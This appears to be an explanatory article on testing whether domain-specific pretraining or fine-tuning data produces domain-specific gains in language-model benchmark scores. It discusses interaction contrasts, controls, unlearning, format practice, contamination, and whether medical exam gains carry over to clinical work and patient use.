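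Removing the effect of size also left much of the agreement between tasks in place, lowering their average rank correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. Kearns reviews a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a general factor explained 66% of the variation across 591 models, and size explained just 25% of that factor. Applying the larger figure, 47%, to MMLU gives a rough idea of how much correlation might remain. If size explained that share of the variation in both STEM and non-STEM ability, their correlation among models of equal size would be (0.965 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47), or about 0.93. The correlation would fall to 0.5 only if size explained 93% of the variation.

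This supports the view that MMLU mostly measures one ability. Half of the models of known size in Xie and colleagues' sample have about 7 billion parameters, so the models must differ in more than size. Some of the other differences may be in general skills, such as reading and handling exam questions, which better training text can improve.

But models can differ in general ability for reasons other than parameter count. Two models of equal size may have trained on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more will usually do better in every category. Correcting for size does not remove this effect from the correlation. The remaining correlation of 0.48 in Kearns's data could reflect the amount of training, a shared ability or both. Kearns makes no causal claim from these data, which come from observing finished models.

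The leaderboards also include few models whose training data differ in the ways a data study needs. About 98% of Xie and colleagues' models are community variants, such as fine-tuned or merged versions of a few base models. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models cover just 50 combinations of family and size. Variants of one base model share nearly all their pretraining text, and developers of different families draw heavily on the same web pages. If hardly any models had much more economics text than others of equal general strength, a correlation across them could not show the effect of economics text.

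Differences between model families are a little more informative, since families differ in their training text as well as their design. Paquin and Jain compared Llama models with models of equal overall ability from the Mixtral, Solar and Yi families. Between 30% and 45% of MMLU's questions showed a moderate or large difference in difficulty between Llama and the other family. These questions were about 7 percentage points more common in STEM than in the rest of MMLU. Models with the same total score can therefore have quite different strengths, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of training text from the effects of architecture or later tuning.

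Benchmark scores can be correlated across finished models and still move in opposite directions when the training data changes. Ruan and colleagues, in work that Kearns reviews, found that a single component captured about 80% of the variation between 77 models on seven benchmarks. But when Wettig and colleagues changed only the mixture of topics, the text that raised the MMLU score lowered the HellaSwag score.

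## Checking that the gain belongs to the domain

To check whether a gain from new training data is specific to that data's domain, developers can train a separate model on each domain's data, score every model in every category, and compare the results with a matched control. Correlations across finished models can't show this, because those models differ in much more than their data.

### The cross-domain table

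Let aᵢⱼ be the gain over the matched control in category j when a model trains on data from domain i. If STEM is 1 and social science is 2, two datasets produce four gains, as in this invented example:

| Training data | Gain in STEM | Gain in social sciences |
|---|---|---|
| STEM | a₁₁ = 3.0 points | a₁₂ = 2.5 points |
| Social science | a₂₁ = 0.5 | a₂₂ = 2.0 |

The interaction contrast measures how far the datasets favour their own categories:

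(a₁₁ − a₂₁) − (a₁₂ − a₂₂) = (3.0 − 0.5) − (2.5 − 2.0) = 2.0 points.

The first bracket is the lead of STEM data over social-science data on STEM questions, and the second is its lead on social-science questions. If one dataset beat the other by the same number of points in every category, the two leads would be equal and the contrast would be zero. A contrast of 2.0 suggests that the content of the data matters.

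The contrast doesn't show which data a developer should use. Social-science data produces a domain-specific gain, since it raises the social-science score four times as much as the STEM score. But STEM data raises the social-science score by 2.5 points, compared with 2.0 for social-science data, so STEM data is the better way to raise that score.

The control's scores cancel out of the contrast, but developers still need them to measure each dataset's gains. If they had underestimated the control by 3 points in both categories, the corrected gains in STEM and social sciences would be 0.0 and −0.5 for the STEM data, and −2.5 and −1.0 for the social-science data. The contrast would still be 2.0, even though neither dataset had improved either score.

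A contrast is also noisier than a single gain, because it combines two comparisons. If the two models differ on 20% of the questions, each comparison has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the contrast has one of about 1.1. The invented result of 2.0 would then just miss significance. The true contrast would have to be about 3.2 points for developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, before allowing for differences between training runs.

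Scores in some categories also rise more than in others with any improvement in the model. In the Flan-T5 family, the social-science score rose 2.3 times as much as the STEM score from the smallest model to the largest. Suppose that STEM data improves only general ability, raising the STEM score by 1.0 point and the social-science score by 2.3, and that social-science data does the same but with twice the effect, raising them by 2.0 and 4.6. The contrast is (1.0 − 2.0) − (2.3 − 4.6) = 1.3 points, although neither dataset taught the model anything specific to its domain.

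Ratios help detect this. In that example, the gain from STEM data is half the gain from social-science data in both categories. In the table above, it is six times as large in STEM and 1.25 times as large in the social sciences, so a difference in general quality can't explain the pattern. But ratios become unreliable when a gain is close to zero.

### A real table, with benchmarks for categories

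For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple filled in a table of this kind for ten benchmarks. For each one, they selected the tenth of a large web collection that most resembled the benchmark's training questions. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of the selected text and scored it on all ten. These are the results for four of the benchmarks, two of which (ARC-Easy and SciQ) test school science:

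| Text selected to resemble | ARC-Easy | SciQ | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.1% | 95.5% | 48.1% | 58.4% |
| SciQ | 80.6% | 95.9% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| MMLU | 78.6% | 95.2% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| HellaSwag | 74.1% | 93.5% | 28.7% | 61.5% |

The contrast is 35.0 points between MMLU and HellaSwag but only 0.9 points between ARC-Easy and SciQ, as expected for two science tests. The choice of pretraining text can therefore have very specific effects, even on abilities that rise together as models get larger.

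Five of the ten models trained on specialised text had a lower average score over the ten benchmarks than a model trained on unfiltered text, which averaged 56.0%. A developer who looked only at the benchmark each text was meant to improve would have missed this.

Text chosen for one test can work as well for another as text chosen specifically for it. The highest score on Lambada, a test of predicting a passage's last word, was 75.7%, and it came from training on text chosen for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Training on text chosen for Lambada gave 75.5%. The researchers treat this as a tie, having trained ten models on one dataset to see how much scores vary by chance.

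### Mathematics text and the social-science score

Marin, an open project for building language models, ran the filtering experiment in which mathematics and science text produced the best social-science scores. The researchers filtered training text for mathematics, engineering, science, social science and the humanities, then compared the results on MMLU, according to the write-up on Weights & Biases. As expected, the mathematics and science text did clearly better in STEM, and the humanities and social-science text did better in the humanities. But the researchers call the social-science result counterintuitive.

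The social-science text may still have had an effect of its own. As the invented table shows, this result could arise simply because that text had a smaller general effect than the mathematics and science text.

The mathematics in economics and econometrics is probably only part of the explanation. Developers can check this by rescoring the existing models without those subjects, without training new ones. If training on mathematics text still gives the highest scores in psychology and sociology, the equations in economics are not the main reason.

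Noise is harder to rule out because the write-up gives only the order of the results, without error bars. Two related sets of text ranked highest, which makes a fluke somewhat less likely than if only one had. But the two sets may share many pages, and all the models answered the same questions, so the two results may not be independent evidence.

General improvement is the most likely explanation. The mathematics and science text also produced the best overall MMLU scores, and social-science scores tend to follow general ability closely.

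This doesn't explain why text chosen for mathematics and science would improve a model generally. The model might learn reasoning from it that is useful in any subject. The Apple researchers found that web text resembling a collection of school-style mathematics problems raised the ten-benchmark average from 56.0% to 60.4%, although none of the ten is mainly a mathematics test. But text resembling arXiv research papers, many of which are highly mathematical, lowered the average from 56.0% to 52.6%, so mathematical content alone is not enough. Short problems with worked answers may help more than papers written for specialists.

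Differences in quality could also come from the filter. Marin used a method from *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025). A language model reads some of a benchmark's development questions, describes what training text would help with them, and then rates samples of text against its description. The "social science" text in Marin's experiment is therefore text that a language model judged useful for the social-science exam. The model may have judged this less accurately for that exam than for the STEM one.

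The variety of the text can also matter. Held and colleagues compared nine ways of mixing sources. The best was a simple rule that spreads training as evenly as possible across sources, whatever their topics, with a limit on repetition. If Marin's social-science text came from fewer kinds of source than its science text, that alone could have limited its social-science scores. Developers who compare domains should therefore try to match their datasets for quality and variety as well as size.

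### Biology gains with and without a control

TheBioCollection, a corpus of 52.6 billion tokens, turns databases of molecules, proteins, genes and cells into text. To test it, Seo, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *TheBioCollection*, took a partly trained model and continued its training on the corpus together with general scientific and web text. They trained a control on the general text alone. Scores run from 0 to 1:

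| Tasks | Before | General text only | General text and corpus | Gain over starting model | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All biology tasks | 0.223 | 0.385 | 0.499 | +0.276 | +0.114 |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 0.234 | 0.297 | 0.645 | +0.411 | +0.348 |
| Locating functional regions in DNA | 0.134 | 0.208 | 0.516 | +0.382 | +0.308 |
| Predicting how cells respond to a change in a gene | 0.015 | 0.624 | 0.498 | +0.483 | −0.126 |

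The overall score more than doubled, but general text accounts for 0.162 of the 0.276 gain, or nearly three-fifths. Predicting cell responses, the task in the last row, shows the largest gain over the starting model, yet the model with the corpus did worse on it than the control. The task is to predict whether the activity of certain genes goes up or down, so guessing should get about half the answers right. If the score is a simple share of correct answers, the starting model, which scored 0.015, probably rarely answered in a form the scoring program could read.

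The "general" text included about 54 billion tokens of biomedical papers, slightly more than the corpus contained. The 0.114 gain therefore measures what the database text adds to biomedical papers, and we can learn little from it about how much biology text helps in total. A control without the papers would probably have scored lower, which would have made the corpus look better. The full model also seems to have trained on more tokens than the control, because the corpus was added to the same general text.

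Seo and colleagues checked for side effects with five general benchmarks. The average fell from 69.9% for the control to 69.0%, and MMLU fell most, from 61.8% to 59.7%. Together with the biology gains, these drops are good evidence that the corpus did not make the model better at everything.

The gain is weaker evidence that the model understands more biology. Gains over the control were largest on tasks for which the corpus contains practice exercises. In the DNA task, for instance, the model has to return a label, exact coordinates and the matching sequence, the same format as in the training exercises. Scores rose by only 0.03 and 0.05 on two tasks for which the corpus mainly offers descriptions: recognising cell types and recognising groups of genes that work together. With 100 test records per task, gains that small are within noise.

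### Taking the data away

If data from a domain produced a specific ability, removing the data should reduce that ability more than others. Developers can also test this, either by filtering the data out and training again or by using unlearning, which trains a finished model to stop producing knowledge of a chosen domain.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, used several unlearning methods to remove knowledge of biosecurity. Each method needs a set of texts that represents the domain. The researchers measured the effect on questions about the domain, on two neighbouring MMLU subjects and on all of MMLU. These are some of the results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

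| Method and text | Domain questions | College biology | College medicine | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 67.5% | 72.9% | 57.8% | 59.6% |
| RR, text chosen by experts | 28.0% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 59.4% |
| RMU, text chosen by experts | 30.9% | 60.4% | 44.3% | 56.9% |
| RR, text filtered by a language model | 37.5% | 25.0% | 22.5% | 28.6% |

With expert-chosen text, the RR method brought the domain score close to the 25% expected from guessing and left everything else nearly unchanged. With the same text, the RMU method also lowered scores in neighbouring subjects by about 13 points, but lowered the overall MMLU score by less than 3. With filtered text, RR damaged the model overall. All three would have looked successful if only the domain questions had been tested.

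Zhu and colleagues combine the effects in a utility score,

U = ½(S_r − S_f),

where S_f is the percentage change on the domain questions and S_r is the average percentage change on general benchmarks. This is half of the difference between the two changes, so it works much like the contrast in the cross-domain table. The researchers also used a version of it to choose their settings, which makes the removals in the table look more specific than a typical attempt would be.

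Even a large loss in one subject can barely change a broad category's score. In a similar experiment on cybersecurity, one removal cut the Mistral model's score on MMLU's computer security subject from 66.0% to 33.7%. That subject contributes 100 questions to the STEM category, so the 32-point fall lowers the STEM score by only about one point.

Unlearning shows less about the effect of training data than retraining without that data does. A low score after unlearning means the model no longer gives the right answers, but it may still have the knowledge. The score also depends on the unlearning method, as the table shows. Retraining measures the data's effect directly, but takes much more compute for a large model.

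In *Typhoon T1*, Taveekitworachai, Manakul and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on 41,755 examples of step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, instruction following, coding, safety and finance. They then repeated the training with each domain left out in turn, which was practical because they were only fine-tuning a model of this size.

Without the finance examples, accuracy on the economics part of MMLU-Pro fell from 40.05% to 25.24%. Accuracy on the whole benchmark also fell, from 27.39% to 20.45%, so the loss was partly general. If all 14 disciplines count equally, the other 13 fell by an average of about 6.3 points. Economics fell by about 8.5 points more than that average, which suggests a domain-specific effect.

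The researchers did not replace the examples they removed, so each of these models also trained on less data. But less data tended to raise the score. The model scored 23.56% on MMLU-Pro with the full set of 55,677 examples and 30.05% with a quarter of them. The smaller training set is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in score when the finance examples were removed, though it could explain a stranger result from the same experiment.

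When Taveekitworachai and colleagues removed the mathematics examples from the training data, accuracy on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro rose from 23.69% to 29.90%, although removing them would be expected to lower it. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems with numerical answers, accuracy fell from 62.09% to 59.51%, which is small enough to be noise. Mathematics made up almost two-fifths of the examples, so the smaller training set may explain the rise. The researchers suggest that the answer format explains it. Their mathematics examples mostly required numerical answers, and without them the model may have adapted better to multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU-Pro.

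### Practice in the question format

Practice with multiple-choice questions can have a large effect on MMLU scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 pretrained models released before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe adding instruction and question-answer data to pretraining, or choosing data by its effect on benchmarks. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU.

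The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. Many of the older models had scored near chance and gained more than 10 points, while the newer ones gained little. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the format of the questions. In a "cloze" version, the model sees the question without the options, and the program checks which option's text the model considers the most likely continuation. The table gives the difference between newer and older models of equal training compute:

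| Benchmark | Options listed | Options not listed |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.8 points | 0.8 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 1.2 |

The questions are the same in both columns. If the newer models had memorised the answers, or knew more, they should also have led when the options were not listed. The researchers conclude that the newer models were mainly better at answering multiple-choice questions.

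Small models are especially sensitive to this kind of practice. Without it, models scored above chance on MMLU only at about the training compute of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they did so at the level of Pythia 410M, which is about the size of many proxy models. In a search with small proxies, a source with many quizzes can therefore look valuable for every subject.

Format practice could produce the puzzle in the invented table. Suppose the STEM data contains many exam questions, and practice on them adds 2 points in each category. If both models and the control had equal practice, the STEM data's gain would fall from 3.0 to 1.0 points in STEM and from 2.5 to 0.5 in social sciences. The contrast would still be 2.0, but the social-science data would now raise the social-science score more, by 2.0 points.

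Some evidence suggests that models process the same content differently in different formats. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied six models that send each token through only some of their parts, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. For each kind of text, they identified the neurons (small computing units) that contributed most to the model's processing. Two samples of multiple-choice text with similar content shared 67% of these neurons on average, and two samples in which the model writes an answer shared 61%. The overlap between multiple choice and written answers was only 35%.

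The overlap between different domains was even lower, at 15–24% in one comparison, so content matters as well as format. The samples came from several datasets, so some of the difference between formats may come from differences in topic. A low overlap also doesn't prove that the model stores its knowledge separately for each format. But the finding is a good reason to check whether a gain on multiple-choice questions also appears in written answers.

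### Leaked questions and text that resembles the test

Format practice tends to raise scores in many categories together, but contamination, in which test questions appear in the training text, can raise just one category's score and so may look like a domain-specific gain when categories are compared. Suppose 5% of MMLU's social-science questions, about 154, are in the new text. If a model answers all of them correctly instead of the 40% it would otherwise have managed, its social-science score rises by 3 points without any learning about social science.

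Only people with access to the training data can directly check whether it overlaps with the test data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public statistics on this overlap. A developer who claims a gain should therefore publish these statistics.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) thoroughly checked 1,535 training tasks for overlap with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It looked first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, then for tasks with the same meaning. This is feasible for a few thousand tasks, but checking meaning in the same way across billions of web pages would take a great deal of computation. Pretraining studies mostly search for shared sequences of words, and the Apple researchers point out that this can't detect a rephrased question.

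In the Apple study, leaked questions made little difference. The model averaged 62.5% on the ten benchmarks when the researchers left overlapping text in, and 62.3% when they removed it. Choosing text that resembled the test questions was no better than choosing text that resembled separate training questions, and even the highest-ranked pages were only moderately similar to any benchmark question. The gains seem to have come from text on similar topics or in a similar style.

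Such gains are real, but they can be limited to the benchmarks used to choose the training text. In longer training runs, the researchers compared text chosen for all ten benchmarks with text chosen by a general quality filter. Models trained on the text chosen for the benchmarks scored 66.5% on those ten, compared with 64.8% for models trained on the filtered text. On 39 other benchmarks, they scored lower, at 44.2% compared with 46.3%.

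Marin's filter carries a similar risk, because its descriptions of useful text come from the benchmark's development questions. Removing leaked questions wouldn't solve this problem, since the selected text can be suited to the test without containing any of its questions.

### Separating knowledge from familiarity

Developers can give all models equal practice in the format, ask the questions without listed options, or write new questions. The explanations for a gain lead to different predictions:

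| Source of the gain | After equal practice | Without listed options | On new questions in the old format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain | remains | remains | remains |
| Practice in multiple choice | mostly disappears | mostly disappears | remains |
| Leaked questions | mostly remains | remains if the model learned the answer's wording | disappears |
| Text that resembles the test | may shrink | may shrink | remains if the new questions are similar |

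In a data study, developers can easily give the domain model and the matched control equal practice by fine-tuning both on the same multiple-choice questions before testing either. The questions should come from a source other than the test, so that the models learn the format without learning the facts being tested.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) proposes this as a general way to compare models, with fine-tuning for each benchmark. Without that fine-tuning, benchmarks often rank models differently. Zhang (2026) reports an average agreement of 0.52 between the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average rank about a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders.

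The result can depend heavily on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They also note that the training questions supplied with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension, while MMLU itself tests knowledge.

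Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model practises on that example to learn the format, then on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers. In this second stage, it receives a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often. Wang and Heckel applied this to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and to versions of it that others had trained further in reasoning. Those versions had led by an average of 27 points in published results, but the lead almost vanished after equal practice. One version, trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead.

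Wang and Heckel interpret this as evidence that many reported gains came from familiarity with the task. Their method may overstate the effect of familiarity, because a model that practises on hundreds of mathematics problems may also get better at mathematics. They found that scores were nearly the same on questions the model had not practised on, so the model had not just adapted to particular questions. But this check can't distinguish familiarity with the format from a real improvement in mathematics.

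Zhang and colleagues say that testing models after equal practice shows what they can achieve after adaptation, while direct testing is still useful for judging a model that is ready for deployment. Someone who will use a model as it is may reasonably care about its familiarity with a format, provided the real work has the same format.

Removing the listed options takes little effort because a program can still score the answers, but it doesn't work for every question. For example, the options in MMLU's moral scenarios make little sense without the list. Written answers are a stricter test because the model must produce the answer itself, but someone then has to judge whether it is right.

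Questions written after the training text was collected are the best protection against leaks. They should cover the same subjects as the old questions without copying their wording, and both the domain model and the control should answer them. If the new questions are harder, both models' scores will fall, but the difference between them will still be informative. The main limit is the number of questions. With 300 new questions and models that differ on 20% of them, a gain must be at least about 7 points for a developer to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

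## Whether category gains carry over to high-stakes work

A developer might show that new medical text raised a model's accuracy on medical exam questions, and that neither noise nor general improvement explains the gain. A hospital would still want to know whether the model has become better at hospital work, which is a question of criterion validity.

Exam scores can be a good guide for a hospital choosing between finished models but a poor one for a developer judging a data mixture. The hospital needs to know whether the model with the higher score will also do better at work, while the developer needs to know whether data that raised a model's score will also improve its work. Medicine has the most evidence on both questions.

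### How exams differ from clinical work

A gain can fail to carry over because the exam and the work involve different material. Developers mostly train medical models on research articles from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) point out that doctors' notes differ from such articles in form, content and language, and contain more jargon and many grammatical errors. Training a model on more articles about a disease may therefore not improve its ability to interpret the notes of a patient who has it.

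Exam questions also supply the facts that a doctor has to ask patients for. *MentalHospital* (2026) tests this with simulated psychiatric interviews. On five objective measures of clinical competence, medical trainees scored an average of 27 percentage points higher than the best specialised medical model, and experienced clinicians scored 37 points higher. The best language models matched or beat the clinicians in ratings of diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, but they gathered information less efficiently in interviews.

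Exam questions are also short, usually a paragraph, whereas a patient's record can run to many pages, most of them irrelevant to the problem at hand. Jeong and colleagues limited several of their tests to notes of at most 3,000 tokens because some models could not process more. Newer models accept far longer texts, but scores on short questions don't measure whether they will find the one line that matters in a long record.

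### Medical models compared with their base models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with the general models they were built from. The models in each pair had the same size and architecture, and differed only in the additional medical training.

For each model and set of questions, the researchers tried all 110 combinations of 11 prompt formats and 10 sets of worked examples on validation questions, then used the best one for the test. If a medical model came with a recommended format, they kept it and varied only the examples. To allow for chance, they resampled the test questions 10,000 times and counted a win only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy was entirely above zero.

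With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons on exam-style questions, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. The extended version of the study gives 12.4%, 49.4% and 38.2%. The first set of figures appears to be averaged over the seven models, and the second over all 89 comparisons.

Less careful testing would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.0% of the exam comparisons. Their share of wins rose to 74.2% when the researchers chose the prompt to suit the medical model, gave the same prompt to the base model and ignored statistical significance. For one pair of models on one MMLU subject, the best prompt formats differed mainly in how they marked the headings "Question" and "Answer". None of the nine original reports on the study's medical models had tested for significance.

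The extended version added clinical notes and three more medical models. When given three worked examples, the medical models won 26.7% of the comparisons on notes, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. This was only 30 comparisons, of ten models on three datasets, and the task in two of the datasets was only to say what an abbreviation in a note stands for. The researchers could use eight datasets when they gave no worked examples, and the results were more even, with 28.0% wins, 36.0% ties and 36.0% losses.

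These results don't show that exam gains fail to carry over, because most of the medical models had no reliable exam gain to begin with. A further experiment is more informative. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions of each dataset before testing them. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Comparisons after fine-tuning | Medical model won | Tied | Lost |
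|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style questions, seven models | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, the same seven models | 1 | 49 | 1 |
| Clinical notes, all ten models | 5 | 68 | 2 |

Medical training raised the seven models' scores on exam-style questions by an average of only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, the models were almost indistinguishable from their base models.

Some of the ties may be small gains that the tests could not detect. Five of the eight note datasets have fewer than 360 test questions. If two models differ on a tenth of the questions, a gain must be at least about 4.7 points for a 350-question test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A gain of 1.6 points would usually count as a tie. The two largest note datasets, with more than 3,300 questions each, could detect gains of about 1.5 points, but all the fine-tuned models did well on the notes, so there was less room for improvement.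 The experiment therefore rules out a large, general benefit for work with notes, but not a small one.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that the base models may already have learned much of the medical material, since public general pretraining datasets often include PubMed articles. In the fine-tuning experiment, medical models built on the newer Llama 3 also tended to win less often than those built on Llama 2. As base models improve, the same medical text may add less.

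### Medical style before medical knowledge

More recent work tracks exam scores and written answers during training. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (November 2026) continued the pretraining of eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on German medical web text. They saved 18 checkpoints of each model over about 9.5 billion tokens, then merged each checkpoint with the original model by blending their parameters, which helps a model keep following instructions.

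The exam questions came from three medical MMLU subjects and from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam, both translated into German. For the written answers, the language model GPT-5-mini compared each checkpoint's replies to 216 medical requests with the original model's.

A model can learn to sound like a medical professional before it has learned the medical facts. Written answers reached 90% of their total improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam accuracy took 3.5 billion. Of the qualities the judge scored separately, helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early, but factual accuracy kept rising until the end of training and closely followed the exam scores.

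The difference in speed is tentative. The researchers could measure both speeds for only six models, and the written answers levelled off first in five of them (p = 0.06). They also measured how far each checkpoint's choice of words had moved from the original model's, which does not require a judge. This shift reached 90% of its total after 1.9 billion tokens, so the style of the answers does seem to settle early.

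These results partly support using exam questions to test a medical data mixture. A judge's preferences may depend a lot on style, while exam accuracy seems to track how factually accurate the answers are. However, the judge's scores for factual accuracy are limited by its medical knowledge, and no doctors checked them.

Doll and colleagues also used HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations from OpenAI with marking criteria written by physicians. They tested the models on 180 conversations in German, most of them machine-translated. Of the eight models, only the two with the clearest exam gains improved. The larger of the two, with 7 billion parameters, rose from about 0.155 to 0.18 out of 1. This is some of the best evidence that exam gains from added data can carry over to a more realistic test.

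But the other six models did not improve on HealthBench, although Doll and colleagues report a loss of exam accuracy for only one of them. A modest exam gain was apparently not enough to raise HealthBench scores. With 180 conversations, small gains or losses could also be noise, and they treat the scores only as a sign of direction.

An earlier study by much the same group included a larger model. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, from April 2026, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the German medical text and merged each with its original:

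| Model | Exam average before | Exam average after | Written answers the judge preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 49.7% | 56.5% | medical model's |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 59.1% | 65.3% | medical model's |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 71.9% | 74.9% | original model's |

Exam scores and written answers both improved for the two smaller models. The largest model's exam average rose by 3.0 points, but the judge rated its written answers worse than before. The researchers suspect that their merging method suits large models less well. The exam gain is also uncertain, since its standard error is about 2 points if we treat the two scores as independent.

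In the April study, the researchers also trained a control, which most such studies lack. It was another copy of the Qwen model, trained on the same amount of random German web text, less than 1% of which was medical. Before merging, the random text raised the exam average by 2.6 points and the medical text raised it by 5.8, so nearly half of the gain did not depend on choosing medical text. On MedQA, the model trained on random text scored slightly higher than the one trained on medical text.

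Doll and colleagues report no such control for the written answers. The judge preferred the medical Qwen model's answers to the original model's by 66% to 33%, but we can't tell how much of that preference came from medical knowledge and how much from practice in German.

### What happens when patients use the model

Exam questions and judged answers don't involve the person who needs help. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read about a medical problem, such as a 20-year-old student's sudden, very severe headache, and imagined having it at home. They then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

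Three groups could consult a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever it normally would, which was mostly internet search or what people already knew. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
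| Model alone recommends the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who had used a model identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course about as often but had 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant condition.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important facts, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were correct. The conditions participants picked from them were hardly more likely to be right.

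These losses are much larger than any gain a developer could get from better medical text. Llama 3 already named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases when it had all the facts, so more medical knowledge could hardly have raised that figure. Better questions and clearer advice might have helped its users much more.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam scores would have predicted the results. They selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' success in the same scenarios. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

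This is strong evidence that a high exam score does not guarantee good results with users, but weaker evidence about whether exams can rank models. There were only three models, and the 236 questions average about 24 for each of the ten scenarios. An accuracy of 80% on 24 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, which would hide a moderate correlation.

When another language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. Simulated patients and people also did well in different scenarios. The interviews in *MentalHospital* may therefore also be a poor guide to how models would do with real patients.

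The trial took place in 2024, and the researchers describe its results as a lower bound because newer or specialised models may do better. They did not vary training data, so the trial can't show what effect a particular mixture would have. In a University of Oxford statement (2026), senior author Adam Mahdi argued that standardised tests alone cannot show whether these systems are safe for public use and called for testing with diverse, real users.

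### Errors that cost more than others

Two participants in the trial sent the model very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In an exam score, the second answer would count as one error, the same as advising an unnecessary trip to a doctor.

A model can become more accurate but less safe. Suppose a model advises 1,000 people and makes 100 mistakes, five of which are missed emergencies. After training on new data, it makes 80 mistakes, ten of which are missed emergencies. Its accuracy has risen from 90% to 92%. But if a missed emergency does 50 times as much harm as any other mistake, the total harm has risen by 65%, from 95 + 5 × 50 = 345 units to 70 + 10 × 50 = 570.

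A developer can look for this by counting serious errors separately. That takes many more test cases than measuring accuracy does, because serious errors are rare. In the example, the change from five missed emergencies to ten could easily be due to chance.

### Exams, realistic tests and doctors' own questions

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as hybrids. Leading models scored 84–90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam but only about 45–69% on tests of practice, including 60% on HealthBench. The paper concludes that exam scores are an insufficient and misleading measure of readiness for clinical use.

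Calling exam scores insufficient evidence of performance in high-stakes work is easier to defend than calling them misleading. A score of 60% on HealthBench, where models earn marks for meeting physicians' criteria, is not comparable with 60% on a multiple-choice exam because the tests use different scales. Lower scores on realistic tests also don't show that exams are poor predictors. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on a practical test than on an exam, both tests would rank the models in the same order.

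Gong and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which models correctly diagnosed 82% of cases from written descriptions but only 62.7% in conversations with patients. Only the source of the facts differed, which supports the view that having to ask questions is an obstacle. Their review also reports that only 5% of 761 earlier evaluations of language models in medicine had used data from real patient care.

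Doctors now put many questions to AI tools. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions from users of OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians. In a blind comparison, 149 practising physicians judged OpenEvidence's answers against those of three leading general models, with each physician assessing questions from their own specialty.

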